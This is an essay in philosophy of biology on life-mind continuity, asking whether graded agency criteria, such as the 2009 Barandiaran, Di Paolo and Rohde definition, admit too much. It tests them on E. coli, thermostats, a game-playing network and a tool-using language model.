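# Life-mind continuity and whether graded agency is too liberal to use

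## The continuity thesis and the charge that it admits too much

Life-mind continuity is the thesis that the organisation distinctive of mind is an enriched form of the organisation distinctive of life. On this view, perceiving and deciding are more elaborate forms of what a cell already does to keep itself going. The idea has roots in Herbert Spencer and John Dewey. In the 1970s, the biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela made it more precise with their theory of autopoiesis (self-production). The theory defines a living thing as a network of processes that keeps making its own parts and its own boundary. In a cell, chemical reactions build the membrane, and the membrane holds the reactions together. Enactivists, the philosophers and cognitive scientists who took up this theory, trace mind back to that self-producing organisation. Thompson (2022), in *Could All Life Be Sentient?*,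 states the thesis in terms of explanation, holding that the concepts that explain life, including agency and value, also explain mind.

If agency (roughly, the capacity to act for goals) is part of what life and mind share, then it doesn't require a brain. It can come in degrees and begin with single cells. Critics reply that a criterion loose enough to include a bacterium will also include thermostats and other simple controllers, and that a word covering all of these is too broad to be useful. The strength of this objection depends on which version of the thesis it is aimed at.

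### Weak, strong, and a third claim that often passes for strong

The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith gave the standard formulations of the continuity thesis in 1994, and Oest (2024) analyses them in *Life-mind continuity*. Weak continuity is the view that anything with a mind is alive, though some living things have no mind. Strong continuity is the view that life and mind share an abstract pattern of organisation, and that the properties characteristic of mind are an enriched version of those fundamental to life.

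Strong continuity doesn't imply that wherever there is life there is some mind, though people often read it that way. The philosopher Matthew Sims calls that separate claim the entailment thesis. Oak trees and mathematicians could share a pattern that amounts to mind only with much enrichment. Some enactivists hold this view. Oest notes that Froese and Di Paolo, for example, think cognition requires a nervous system. Strong continuity doesn't automatically imply weak continuity either, because the shared pattern might be necessary for life but not sufficient. Something could then have much of what it takes to be alive, and a mind as well, without being alive. Oest recommends separating the question of what mind consists in from the question of which things have one, because the labels "weak" and "strong" conflate them.

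In *Mind in Life or Life in Mind?*, Wheeler (2011) finds the same ambiguity in the word "enriched". On the first reading, certain non-mental properties of living things, once enriched, give rise to mind in some of them. On the second, the properties are mental from the start, and enrichment takes place entirely within the mental. Wheeler thinks the first reading is the natural one and attributes the second to Thompson. He objects that the second amounts to something like panpsychism (the view that all matter has a mental side), because it hides the problem of how mind arose instead of solving it.

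So the charge of admitting too much applies mainly to the entailment thesis. A believer in strong continuity can call a bacterium merely a precursor. But Rosslenbroich, Kümmell and Bembé (2024), in *Agency as an Inherent Property of Living Organisms*, are open to the charge because they hold that there is no life without agency. They also add further levels above the basic one, such as directed agency and directed agency with extended flexibility.

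### Degrees, dimensions and thresholds

"Agency comes in degrees" can mean two things. In the simple sense, every system has a position on one scale, so for any two systems, either one has more agency or they are level. In the multidimensional sense, each system has separate scores for different dimensions, such as how far it maintains itself and how far ahead it looks. Systems are then only partially ordered, with x ranking above y only if x scores at least as high on every dimension and higher on at least one. If x scores higher on self-maintenance and y on look-ahead, neither is more of an agent than the other.

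López-Díaz and Gershenson (2026), in *A Matter of Time*, build a multidimensional theory. They delete specified relations from a formal diagram of a self-producing system and order the resulting diagrams by which relations they retain, though some pairs cannot be ordered. On their account, an agent must be goal-directed and must also adjust how it interacts with its surroundings in anticipation of what may happen. They observe that the field has no consensus on the threshold at which a merely self-organising or goal-directed system becomes an agent.

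Setting a threshold is a further decision under either notion. On a single scale, someone picks a value t and treats systems with a(x) ≥ t differently. On a profile, someone has to set a minimum for particular dimensions or choose weights that combine the dimensions into one number. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026), a proposal for classifying AI systems, uses a single-scale threshold that it calls an "agenthood minimum". A thermostat has a goal of sorts, its setpoint, but it only compares the temperature with that setpoint and never appraises what the reading means in its situation. It therefore fails the minimum and is classified as a delegated system, not a delegated agent.

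*We Built a Mirror and Mistook It for a Mind* (2026) defends a theory of consciousness under which a bacterium or an engineered controller would have a minimal form of subjecthood if it met the theory's conditions. The paper accepts this consequence rather than adding a complexity threshold solely to exclude simple adaptive systems. This seems methodologically right, because a line drawn only to exclude embarrassing cases gives no evidence that those cases lack the property in question. A line drawn for a practical purpose doesn't face this problem, since it needn't imply anything about which systems have the property.

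### Five test systems

Five systems are enough to show where the proposed criteria differ. The first is a falling rock, which moves toward the lowest point it can reach but does nothing to get around a ledge in its way. The second is a room thermostat, which switches the heating on and off to keep the room at a temperature somebody else chose.

The third is a swimming *Escherichia coli* bacterium. In *Mind, Matter, and Metabolism*, Godfrey-Smith describes how it steers. The cell compares the level of good or bad chemicals it senses now with the level a few seconds earlier. It swims straight on if conditions are improving and tumbles into a random new direction if they are getting worse. Its metabolism maintains the cell as it swims.

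The remaining two systems are artificial. One is a frozen game-playing policy, a network trained to play a game such as Go, whose parameters no longer change while it is in use. It takes in a board position and outputs a move. It may beat every human, but its continued existence doesn't depend on winning and it learns nothing from losing. The other is a language model that uses tools to work on a long task. To find and fix a bug in a large program, for example, it reads files, runs commands, checks the results and revises its plan, possibly for hours. Its parameters may also be fixed, but the growing record of the task serves as its memory.

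Many safety arguments have a premise about systems that pursue goals, so they apply to the last two systems only if those systems count as agents in the sense the premise requires. Regulators care because, when a law attaches duties to agents, companies must be able to tell from its definition which of their products the duties apply to.

### Liberal and chauvinist criteria

The terms "liberal" and "chauvinist", for criteria that include too much or too little, come from a dispute about the mind in general. Block's *Troubles with Functionalism*, first published in 1978, criticised functionalism, the view that a mental state is whatever state plays a certain causal role between inputs, outputs and other mental states. Functionalists had accused behaviourists, who identified mental states with dispositions to behave, of liberalism, or ascribing mental properties to things that don't have them.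 They had accused physicalists, who identified pain with a brain state, of chauvinism, or denying mental properties to things that do have them, such as a possible creature with a mind and no brain.

Block accused functionalists of both liberalism and chauvinism. He considers a toy theory on which skin damage causes pain, pain causes worry and a cry of "ouch", and worry wrinkles the brow. One could easily build a machine with artificial skin, a brow, a tape-recorded "ouch" and two internal states connected as the theory requires. The machine would satisfy the definition but feel nothing. Against more elaborate theories, Block imagines a human-looking body whose head contains a crowd of little men, each carrying out one entry in a table that describes how a real person functions. Functionalists can tighten the definition to exclude such cases, for example by tying it more closely to empirical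 psychology, but Block argues that any version of functionalism that avoids liberalism in this way is chauvinist.

Criteria of agency also risk being too liberal or too strict. In *Concepts of Agency*, Moss (2024) reports the range of definitions that the philosopher Samir Okasha lays out. The minimal definition counts any action whose motive force lies inside the system as agency, while the maximal one requires activity that expresses a prior mental intention. The first looks liberal, and the second excludes nearly all of biology.

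A criterion can also be both too broad and too narrow. Schlicht (2018), in *Does Separating Intentionality From Mental Representation Imply Radical Enactivism?*, objects that enactivists equate the realm of cognition with the realm of biology, which is too broad for a science of cognition and leaves no room for artificial intelligence. Soto and Sonnenschein (2025), in *Could Machines Develop Autonomous Agency?*, reach a similar conclusion about agency. They think it unlikely that machines could develop even minimal agency of their own, and they attribute any appearance of it to the people who built the machine. On that view, the language model's performance over a long task, however impressive, is weak evidence of its own agency.

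Block's definitions assume there is already a fact about which things have minds. His example of the machine with the tape-recorded "ouch" is persuasive because hardly anyone believes it feels pain. There is no such agreement about whether bacteria are agents, so calling a criterion "too liberal" because it includes *E. coli* assumes that bacteria are not agents, which is the point in dispute.

### Three different complaints

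Critics who say that graded agency is too liberal may have any of three complaints in mind, and each needs its own answer.

One complaint is that the criterion counts the wrong things. The biologist and philosopher James DiFrisco, in Quanta Magazine's *Is Life Just Different?* (2026), argues that "agency" gets its meaning from how people talk about one another, in terms of belief, intention and deliberation, and that nobody has shown how to apply the word to organisms where those terms don't apply. *Is the 'Agent' Paradigm a Limiting Framework for Next-Generation Intelligent Systems?* (2025) has a milder version of the worry: one can describe a bacterium abstractly as an agent pursuing its own maintenance, but at the risk of anthropomorphism. López-Díaz and Gershenson, who start from the nature of life, say that a flame, a hurricane, a thermostat and a cell can all display stable behaviour,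 but that the norms governing their persistence have different origins. Anyone who makes this complaint needs an independent reason for the verdict on each case.

Another complaint is that the criterion counts everything. If agency required only that an observer could name a state towards which a system tends, the falling rock would qualify, with the ground as its goal. López-Díaz and Gershenson make a related criticism of accounts that derive agency from a system's keeping to its expected states, since pendulums, power grids and candles may all be described that way. If every system meets a criterion, we learn nothing about a system by finding that it does. But a criterion escapes this complaint if it excludes even one thing on principle, such as the rock.

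The third is that the criterion may identify agents correctly without settling anything. Okasha told Quanta Magazine that agency often seems "no more than a fancy synonym" for plasticity, the ability of an organism to respond differently in different circumstances, which biologists have always recognised. DiFrisco and Gawne (2025), in *Biological agency*, go further and call agency a concept without a research programme. They argue, in part, that "it did this because of its agency" explains nothing. Ball, in *A response to 'Biological agency'*, replies that their target is too broad. The biologist Sonia Sultan, whom they criticise, insists that the presence of agency in organisms is a testable hypothesis about physical processes. The neuroscientist Kevin Mitchell rejects fixed all-or-none criteria altogether, and his colleague Henry Potter wants empirical indicators for the different dimensions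 of agency. Such indicators would answer the objection, but the essay in Quanta Magazine concedes that no theory of the required kind exists yet.

This last complaint is the hardest to answer, because it applies even if everyone agrees about every case. Two people could give all five test systems the same scores and still not know what to predict or do differently. In *Agency, goal directedness, and the levels of biological organization*, Bourrat and Barron (2026) sensibly separate whether something is a candidate for goal-directedness from whether it is useful to explain it that way. They allow that such explanations can be shorter and less computationally demanding than a step-by-step account of the mechanism. DiFrisco and Gawne are writing about evolutionary biology, and a notion could be useless there but still useful for sorting machines.

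### Two doors

Bacteria and thermostats count as agents for different reasons, but critics who find graded agency too liberal tend to cite them together, as though any criterion that admits one must admit the other.

One kind of criterion for agency is based on life. It requires that a system produce and maintain itself, and that what it does serve that end. *E. coli* meets this criterion, but a thermostat doesn't, however well it regulates the room, because a factory made it and its switching does nothing to renew its parts. Godfrey-Smith makes a parallel point about experience. The view that all living things have some experience has a startling implication for bacteria, he says, but it doesn't extend to rocks, thermostats or phones. He contrasts this with the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi's theory, which ties consciousness to the integration of information and so extends it to simple switching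 devices.

The other door is behaviour. Here the criterion asks only whether the system senses and responds in a way that brings about some target, or, in Daniel Dennett's version, whether one predicts it better by ascribing goals to it. Thermostats may well pass along with bacteria. *Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon* (2025) notes that some approaches in AI do extend agency this far, and cites the textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, whose most basic kind of agent follows fixed rules from current input to action. (*E. coli*, with its few seconds of memory, arguably sits a little higher on their list.)

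The continuity thesis may allow cognition without life, so we can't exclude thermostats merely because they aren't alive. On Wheeler's reading of Thompson's book *Mind in Life* (2007), cognition requires a network of processes that sustain one another and that regulates itself to stay viable, while life also requires a physical boundary that the network makes for itself. A robot with such a network but no such boundary would have cognition without life. Wheeler admits that other passages in the book support the opposite reading. Thermostats don't count as cognitive on either reading, because their parts don't depend on one another for their production, but on Wheeler's reading an artefact of some other design could.

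The continuity thesis ties agency to self-producing organisation, so showing that a behavioural test admits thermostats does not count against it. Pointing out that thermostats lack this organisation, however, gives no reason to think that bacteria are agents. The Go player and the language model easily pass a behavioural test, but neither produces or maintains itself. The bacterium therefore has more agency than the language model if the standard is life, and far less if the standard is flexible pursuit of a target. The case for using life as the standard rests on an argument that metabolism gives a system something of its own to act for.

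## From self-maintenance to agency in living systems

The argument begins with the self-producing network that Maturana and Varela took to define a living cell. Enactivists call such a network autonomous, but "self-producing organisation" is clearer because people use "autonomous" in a different sense for AI systems that run without supervision.

A cell's molecules keep breaking down, and the cell would fall apart if the reactions that replace them stopped. A rock, by contrast, persists without doing anything. In the 1960s the philosopher Hans Jonas based an account of life on this difference. An organism keeps its form while matter passes through it, so it doesn't depend on any particular atoms, but it must keep taking in new ones. Enactivists call this constant risk of collapse precariousness.

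If a system exists only as long as it keeps doing certain things, some conditions help it to continue and others threaten it. Glucose, for example, is food only in relation to an organism that can live on it, such as a bacterium. But this standard is crude, as Ezequiel Di Paolo pointed out in 2005. As Wheeler explains the point, the system either survives a disturbance or it doesn't, and nothing yet makes one surviving state better than another. Di Paolo therefore added adaptivity, the requirement that the system somehow monitor its state relative to the limits of its survival and change its behaviour to improve its position. A bacterium that swims towards more glucose does this. Thompson concludes in *Mind in Life* that such a system acts by norms of its own. The bacterium's purposes come from the way its parts produce and sustain one another, whereas an artefact's come from its designer.

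It isn't obvious that self-production must lead to regulation. Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, in *Defining Agency* (2009), hold that it does sooner or later, because living things are fragile, and that life is therefore sufficient for agency. As far as Godfrey-Smith knows, every bacterial genome sequenced so far includes genes for responding to signals, but he leaves open whether metabolism requires such responses or they are a useful addition that evolves quickly. The extreme case is *Carsonella*, which lives inside the cells of sap-sucking insects and has 182 genes, only one of them for signalling. It can't make its own membrane, and he thinks it is probably better regarded as part of the insect's cell, so it isn't a clear counterexample. Still, an early metabolism in a comfortable enough environment might have survived without regulating anything, in which case it would have been alive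 without being an agent.

### The 2009 definition

Barandiaran and colleagues turned this line of thought into a definition. They complain that earlier definitions use words such as "sensing", "action" and "goal", which are as unclear as "agency" itself. They start instead from a description they hope nobody will dispute: an agent is a system that does something by itself, according to some goal or norm, in an environment. They derive three conditions from it.

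Individuality means that the system marks itself off from its surroundings. A cell does this by making its own boundary, whether or not anyone observes it. A desk, a lamp and a computer, by contrast, form a "workplace" only because an observer groups them together. If a system were an individual only because an observer treated it as one, we would have to explain what makes the observer an individual, and appealing to a second observer would raise the same question.

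Interactional asymmetry means that the system is the source of what it does. This turns out to be hard to pin down. If the source is whatever supplies the energy, a gliding bird hardly acts at all, since the wind does most of the work. Statistical measures of influence do no better with a person who dives off a cliff and a person who falls off it, because gravity dominates both descents for all but a split second. So Barandiaran and colleagues settle for something weaker than causation, which they call modulation and write like this:

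dS/dt = F_Q(S, E)

dE/dt = G_Q(S, E)

Δp = H_T(S), where p ∈ Q

S is the state of the agent, E is the state of the environment, and Q is all the conditions and constraints on their interaction. The first two equations are symmetrical because the rate of change on each side depends on the states of both. The third breaks this symmetry because, during some interval T, the agent's state changes p, which is part of Q. When the diver's muscles contract in a jump, the ground stops supporting the body, and the first two equations then apply under new constraints. The same jump on flat ground has a different result because the rest of Q is different.

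They admit that a modeller can often choose whether to treat something as a parameter or as another variable. This is awkward because the verdict then depends on the observer's choices, which the first condition was supposed to prevent.

Normativity means that the system modulates the interaction in relation to a norm that it generates itself. Planets can't fail to obey the law of gravity, but an organism can fail to keep itself fed. Barandiaran and colleagues apply the three conditions to five cases:

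| Case | Is it an individual? | Is it the source of the interaction? | Does the interaction follow its own norm? | Is it an agent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gas in a container | No | No | No | No |
| Cell undergoing passive osmosis | Yes | No | Yes, if the osmosis benefits the cell | No |
| Person with a Parkinson's tremor | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Kitten warmed by its mother | Yes | No | Yes | No |
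| Bacterium performing metabolism-dependent chemotaxis (movement towards or away from chemicals) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The gas has limits only because of its container. The tremor starts inside the person, but no norm governs it. The kitten gets what it needs, but the mother cat brings it about. Water crosses the cell's membrane without the cell doing anything. Only the bacterium both needs the result and produces it. These verdicts apply to interactions rather than things, so a kitten that crawls towards its mother would presumably pass.

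The full definition makes this explicit. A system S is an agent for a particular coupling C with an environment E if and only if:

1. S is a self-producing network that is open to its environment. Each process in it depends on at least one other process in the network and enables at least one other, and would tend to run down in isolation. E consists of the outside processes that affect S and that S affects. S needs certain conditions, which its own organisation specifies and which depend on E.
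2. S modulates C adaptively. It changes the constraints on the coupling, and the change helps to maintain some of the processes that make up S.

The network of dependent processes supplies the individual, and what the network needs supplies the norm. Asymmetry comes from the second clause.

### How *E. coli* passes

Bechtel and Bich (2021), in *Grounding cognition*, describe how *E. coli* steers. The cell has five to ten flagella, each a filament with a motor at its base. When all the motors turn counterclockwise, the filaments work together and push the cell forward in a run. When one or more turn clockwise, the filaments separate and the cell tumbles. A protein called CheY makes a motor turn clockwise by binding to its base, which it does when it carries a phosphate group. The cell runs for longer when it has less phosphorylated CheY.

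Receptors in the membrane control the amount of phosphorylated CheY, a protein, in the cell. *E. coli* has five types of receptor, including one that responds to serine, one to aspartate and one to oxygen. When a molecule binds to the outer part of a receptor, the receptor changes shape all the way to its inner end. This alters the activity of CheA, the enzyme that starts the phosphorylation of CheY. Attractants lower the amount of phosphorylated CheY and repellents raise it.

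The cell's few seconds of memory depend on chemical tags called methyl groups. One enzyme constantly attaches them to the receptors, and another removes them at a rate that depends on recent signalling. After a strong signal the receptors carry more tags, so it takes an even stronger signal to produce the same effect. This lets the cell track gradients over concentrations spanning five orders of magnitude. Yet, as Barandiaran and colleagues note, the bacterium has access only to one quantity that goes up or down, and only an observer sees the gradient in space.

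The bacterium makes its own membrane, and it changes how it interacts with the surrounding water by reversing its motors. Its runs towards food also sustain the metabolism that builds and powers its receptors and motors. The bacterium therefore seems to satisfy all three conditions.

But the tie to metabolism is looser than this suggests. Bechtel and Bich report that the oxygen receptor also responds to the cell's energy status. The aspartate pathway, as they describe it, contains no step that detects whether the cell can use the aspartate. It looks like a reflex that usually benefits the cell, which is enough to meet the definition as worded. In a footnote, however, Barandiaran and colleagues add that the modulation must come from the system as a whole and not from a subsystem that follows a fixed norm. They also list the status of reflexes among their open questions. The table restricts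 its verdict to *metabolism-dependent* chemotaxis, and the verdict depends heavily on that restriction.

### The rock, the thermostat and the machines

The rock is easy. Its parts hold together without any process having to run, it modulates nothing, and it can't fail to fall.

A thermostat changes the conditions in the room, so it has something like asymmetry. But it doesn't maintain itself, and someone else sets its norm. If the boiler breaks, the room gets cold but the thermostat is unharmed. On a looser reading of the three conditions, where an observer may draw the boundary and supply the goal, the thermostat could count as an agent, but the 2009 wording excludes that reading.

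The frozen Go player fails because it optimises an externally fixed function, and Barandiaran and colleagues explicitly say that such a system should not be treated as a model of agency. They require that an agent benefit or suffer from what it does in a way that matters for its continued activity. Losing a game has no such effect on the Go player. A company might delete a weak player and keep a strong one, but then the company is maintaining the player.

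The language model is a harder case because the definition doesn't require chemistry. Each step of a long task uses the record left by earlier steps and makes later steps possible, which is at least a little like a network of processes that enable one another. If the model shortens its record when it gets too long, that also helps the task continue. But an outside program keeps the loop running, and nearly everything the model does is aimed at fixing the bug, not at keeping itself going. So the model fails the definition too, though I think less clearly than the thermostat does.

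Barandiaran and colleagues first remark that an insect-like robot seems to be a minimal agent. They then observe that people usually call robots agents only because a chassis holds the parts together and the behaviour meets a designer's criteria, neither of which satisfies the first condition. Yet they insist that life isn't necessary for agency. The interdependent processes could be patterns of neural activity, loops of sensing and moving, or social habits. A robot might qualify if its habits survived only by being exercised and it regulated its behaviour to maintain them. They call this approach almost unexplored, so their verdict applies to robots as engineers build them, not to every possible machine.

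Read literally, the definition may already include a device as simple as a robot vacuum cleaner, which drives back to its dock when its battery runs low. The charge powers the motors, the motors bring the robot to the dock, and docking restores the charge. Each of these processes depends on another and would eventually stop without it, and the robot changes its behaviour in a way that keeps them going. Barandiaran and colleagues would surely object that the robot doesn't make its own parts. But their first clause requires processes that sustain one another, and by dropping the restriction to metabolism they made it harder to require more than that.

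### Whether survival is a norm

*E. coli* dies if it takes in no nutrients. From this fact about what the bacterium needs to persist, Barandiaran and colleagues infer that there is something it *ought* to do, for itself, not for an observer. They quote Jonas, who wrote of metabolism that "'To be' is its intrinsic goal." But dying is a failure only if persisting already counts as success. A tornado also persists only while air keeps moving in a pattern that the tornado helps to sustain, yet nobody thinks it has failed when it dissipates.

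A tornado does nothing to prevent its own end, while a cell regulates itself. This difference is a causal fact, and it's hard to see how it could turn persistence into an obligation. But a cell's organisation does supply a standard that doesn't depend on anyone's interests, because we can work out from it which changes help to keep the cell going. To say whether a thermostat is working well, by contrast, we have to know what temperature somebody wanted. The cell's standard is a norm only in the thin sense in which a plant needs water. It separates bacteria from thermostats, but it doesn't show that anything matters to a bacterium.

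Even the thin norm has difficulty accounting for mistakes. Barandiaran and colleagues want agents to be capable of failure, yet they define an adaptive change as one that contributes to maintaining the system. Suppose a bacterium swims towards a poison because the poison binds to a food receptor. Taken literally, the definition implies that the bacterium isn't an agent in that interaction, so it isn't acting badly. The definition could instead require that the change *usually* contribute, but then it would have to specify which circumstances count as usual. The environment in which the bacterium's ancestors evolved is a natural candidate, but the cell's present organisation doesn't determine that this is the relevant environment.

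Evolution also suggests a norm that competes with self-maintenance. Godfrey-Smith treats metabolism and reproduction as two sides of life and sees no point in asking which is primary. A honeybee that stings a mammal usually dies, so stinging fails by the standard of the bee's own survival, but it may benefit the colony. Enactivists can reply that the colony is also a self-producing network, as Thompson holds. That may be right, but if we choose which network sets the norm only after seeing what the behaviour preserves, the norm no longer explains the behaviour.

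Bechtel and Bich attribute norms even to single molecules. Some enzymes have a second binding site, and a molecule that attaches there changes how the enzyme works. Bechtel and Bich call this a minimal decision, made according to a norm built into the enzyme, partly because the enzyme's structure determines how it will act, but the same is true of the metal strip in an old thermostat. Their better reason is that the organism builds and supplies the enzyme, which in turn helps to maintain the organism. On this view, the norm depends on the whole process by which the organism maintains itself, so a component removed from that process has no norm, however sophisticated its response.

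### Shared organisation and sameness of kind

Even if the bacterium has a norm of its own, its agency may differ in kind from ours. In *Emergence and Autonomous Agency*, Barandiaran (2025) defends a strong continuity between the two, arguing that we need the concepts of norm, intention and reason to describe goal-directed systems from the protocell to the human being.

Wheeler doubts that physical self-production contributes as much as enactivists think. Di Paolo argued in 2005 that adaptivity must rest on a system that produces its own physical boundary, since otherwise an observer merely reads significance into what the system does. Wheeler answers that if processes depend on one another for their existence, each is a product and a producer of the others, which was supposed to be all that having a purpose of one's own required. Thompson counts nervous systems as self-producing in this broader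 sense, though the boundary that defines them isn't a membrane. If a nervous system can be self-producing without a membrane, it's hard to see what the membrane adds in a cell. This objection is functionalist because it explains purpose by a system's organisation, and it doesn't rule out machines.

Wheeler also sketches a different continuity between life and mind, based on coding. Triplets of chemical letters in RNA specify the amino acids of a protein. The pairing is arbitrary, in the sense that other molecules could have played the same informational role, and separate machinery reads the code. Genes never fix the outcome alone. In Mississippi alligators, for example, nest temperature determines the sex of the young. Wheeler thinks that neural states guide action in much the same way. A driver who reaches San Jose by following road signs is guided partly by the brain and partly by the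 road. Life and mind therefore share a pattern, though nobody concludes from this that genes have minds.

Wheeler concedes that talk of coding may not extend from proteins to whole traits, but his example still illustrates the general point. Living things and thinking things share many patterns, and finding one of them in a bacterium doesn't show that the bacterium has what the pattern supports in us.

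Thompson warns, as Wheeler acknowledges, that minimal cognition involves neither belief nor consciousness, and he distrusts the vocabulary of information and representation. This warning makes his view of bacteria more modest, but it also weakens the claim that their agency and ours are of one kind. Di Paolo and his colleagues had already conceded most of what Wheeler wants on the membrane in their 2009 definition, which keeps precariousness but drops the requirement of metabolism. The remaining dispute is whether a system has to be at risk for its goals to be its own.

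Godfrey-Smith defends the importance of metabolism without giving up functionalism. Water molecules strike each larger molecule in a cell trillions of times a second, and the cell works by biasing this random motion, whereas a macroscopic machine pushes its parts around. Living systems also change a little whenever they operate, while engineers design computers to change as little as possible with use. Godfrey-Smith counts these as differences in what the systems do, not just in what they are made of. He accepts that a robot can really perceive and learn in a coarse sense of those words, but he doubts whether a conventional computer could match the finer functional profile that may matter for experience like ours.

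Agency raises the same problem of grain. The description "uses memory to adjust its behaviour towards a target" fits both *E. coli* and the language model, but if we add "and thereby keeps its own metabolism going", it fits only *E. coli*. An enactivist could reply that the choice isn't arbitrary, because the right description includes all the processes that keep the network in existence and no others. That seems a better answer than an appeal to chemistry as such, but it persuades only those who already think that a goal has to be tied to self-maintenance, and a functionalist has no reason to assume this.

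### A threshold with a scale above it

The definition is all-or-nothing in form, since it is stated with "if and only if" and the table's last column contains only yes and no. Barandiaran and colleagues write that normativity can be stronger or weaker, but they illustrate this with degrees of improvement and adequacy. A bacterium in poor conditions does worse than one in rich conditions but is no less an agent. Di Paolo's gradient of better and worse states also ranks outcomes for an agent rather than degrees of agency.

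They introduce degrees of agency when they discuss space and time. *E. coli* has access only to the recent rise or fall of a signal. They cite a proposal that honeybees find the hive again by restoring an ordered series of visual snapshots. Some animals also use distances, and humans can reason about space and time in symbols. Barandiaran and colleagues regard these as increasingly complex forms of agency but offer no way to measure the increase. On their account, a system that fails the first condition is not an agent however complex its abilities, so neither a thermostat nor a language model that can repair a large program qualifies.

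One could instead grade the first condition by how much of itself a system maintains. The vacuum cleaner maintains its charge, while the bacterium maintains nearly all of itself. On that scale, the vacuum cleaner would rank above the Go player and probably above the language model.

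## Whether bacteria belong among the agents

*E. coli* is an agent by the 2009 definition, whether or not it has anything like a mind. The philosopher Fred Adams, in *Cognition Wars* (2018), denies that bacteria or plants have any cognition, and thinks biologists who ascribe it to them are talking about something else. Lyon, in *The cognitive cell* (2015), takes the kind of view Adams opposes. She reviews evidence that bacteria have capacities we would normally call cognitive, and finds parallels with more complex organisms in molecular mechanism as well as function.

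Adams writes about cognition rather than agency, but his argument matters because he says what cognition requires, which critics who call the biological approach too permissive rarely do.

### What Adams requires of cognition

Adams's criterion concerns intentionality, the property mental states have of being about something. As Sims quotes and reconstructs it in *A Continuum of Intentionality*, behaviour is cognitive only if internal states with conceptual content drive it. Such states can be true or false of things outside the system. Cognition builds them from sensory information by changing its format, raising it "to the level of meaning and not just information".

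Adams uses a warming room to illustrate how thoughts, unlike sensory information, distinguish between two descriptions of one event. Someone who senses the rising temperature also senses that the average kinetic energy of the air molecules is rising, because these are the same event. But she can *think* that the room is getting warmer without thinking about molecules.

Some marine bacteria support this point. Schlicht describes species that survive only where there is no oxygen and contain tiny magnets that steer them towards oxygen-free water. If someone moves one from the southern hemisphere to the northern, the magnets steer it towards oxygen-rich water, where it dies. Philosophers have suggested that the magnet represents "anaerobic water", which would make the bacterium wrong about where the oxygen is, or "north", which would make it right about the magnetic field. Nothing in the bacterium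 seems to favor either interpretation. Adams can say that the magnet carries information about both without meaning either.

Segundo-Ortin and Calvo report in *Are plants cognitive?* that he also thinks plants and bacteria respond only to present conditions and in a fixed way. He has compared plants to garage doors, according to Ortin in *The Philosophy Of Plant Cognition*. This claim about how they respond is separate from the one about meaning. Evidence that a cell prepares for the future would count against it, but wouldn't show that any state of the cell is true or false.

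Three of the five test systems fail Adams's criterion: the rock, the thermostat and *E. coli*. The verdict on the Go player and the language model depends on whether their internal states mean anything, which is as contested as whether they are agents.

The criterion also excludes a good deal of what people do. A baseball outfielder can catch a fly ball by running so that the ball keeps a steady position in his field of view, and Sims points out that this takes no concepts. Adams defends his criterion as a report of what cognitive scientists mean by "cognition", but they have spent forty years studying this sort of skill. He could reply that only part of their work is about cognition, but he would then have to identify that part without using his own criterion, or the argument would be circular. I think Sims is right, though his objection damages only the reason Adams gives for his line and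 leaves the difference between carrying information and meaning something intact.

### Agents without cognition

Adams's argument has implications for agency only if agency presupposes cognition. Fulda (2017), in *Natural Agency*, calls that assumption Cartesian and rejects it. He argues that anyone who accepts it must treat bacteria as either mere automata or full cognizers. He thinks they are neither, because their behavior is too adaptive for a mere machine but they lack the open-ended responsiveness to rational norms that cognitive agents have.

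Fulda instead defines agency as the capacity to respond to affordances, the opportunities for action that surroundings offer to a particular organism. A sugar gradient, for example, gives a bacterium the opportunity to swim toward more sugar. Denis Walsh had defended a similar view in 2015. As Sims explains it, a system must have goals to encounter its conditions as opportunities, and it also needs a repertoire of responses to them. Repertoires vary in size, so agency comes in degrees, and bacteria have little of it.

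In 2009, Tyler Burge allowed for primitive agency without representation. Kiverstein and Sims (2021) cite him in *Is free-energy minimisation the mark of the cognitive?* when they credit plants and microorganisms with purposive agency. Burge is far stricter about perception. In *Origins of Objectivity* (2010), he requires that a perceptual state be accurate or inaccurate, and he distinguishes accuracy from helping the organism survive. Sims reports that Burge speculatively extends perception as far down the evolutionary tree as arachnids. Together, these views allow a bacterium to act without perceiving anything.

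On these views, an organism can lack cognition and still be an agent. But they make the bacterium's agency less interesting to anyone who hoped it would explain mind. If acting and thinking are separate achievements, then by showing that a cell acts, we show only that it has something thinking creatures also have. Defenders of strong continuity can accept this, unless they think the shared properties are already mental.

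A wide range of creatures also falls between bacteria and those that respond to reasons. A spider perceives, by Burge's standard, but it's doubtful that it can respond to rational norms in an open-ended way. Fulda's distinction seems to leave it in the same class as *E. coli*, differing only in degree. Sims adds that Walsh's account doesn't distinguish between reacting to a change and preparing for one.

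### Reacting and preparing

Sims draws his own line at that distinction, placing cognition "only from allostasis up". Homeostasis, in his usage, is purely reactive. The organism corrects a quantity when it moves away from the value the organism needs, as in shivering in the cold. Allostasis means giving up some stability now to protect it later, as in growing a thicker coat in autumn. Sims therefore agrees with Adams that cognition requires intentionality, but he requires much less of it.

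Sims's main example is yeast. Some wild strains prefer glucose but can also live on galactose once they have built the machinery to digest it. Building it takes a lot of resources, but these strains start when glucose begins to fall, up to 3.8 hours before it runs out. Sims's general rule is that if condition A is regularly followed by condition B, and the organism or its ancestors have become sensitive to this, then detecting A directs the organism's internal dynamics at B before B arrives. He places the state higher on a continuum of intentionality the further ahead B lies. At the top are human thoughts about events years away, which need not lead to any behaviour.

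This lets Sims answer the charge that his account is too permissive. Even if every organism does some things that count as agency, much of what it does is ordinary homeostasis, which doesn't count. He also excludes moons. A moon slows as it approaches the farthest point of its orbit, but it has no stable state to maintain and has learnt nothing.

Still, the boundary between anticipation and reaction is less clear than Sims needs. He allows the link between a cue and its outcome to be learned through evolution, so an inherited response to a reliable cue can count as anticipation. Blinking when something flies at the eye then qualifies, because approaching objects regularly hit it, but blinking is a textbook reflex. Chemotaxis is equally hard to classify. A run towards food usually takes *E. coli* to even better conditions, but it is also a reaction to a change that has already happened.

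Ranking organisms by how far ahead they prepare also has odd results. The yeast prepares hours ahead and the outfielder only seconds, so the yeast ranks higher. Sims anticipates something like this when he calls the measure one heuristic among several and says that format and compositionality (whether complex contents are built from simpler ones) are largely independent dimensions. But then his continuum is a profile of several scores, one of which is again for Adams's conceptual format.

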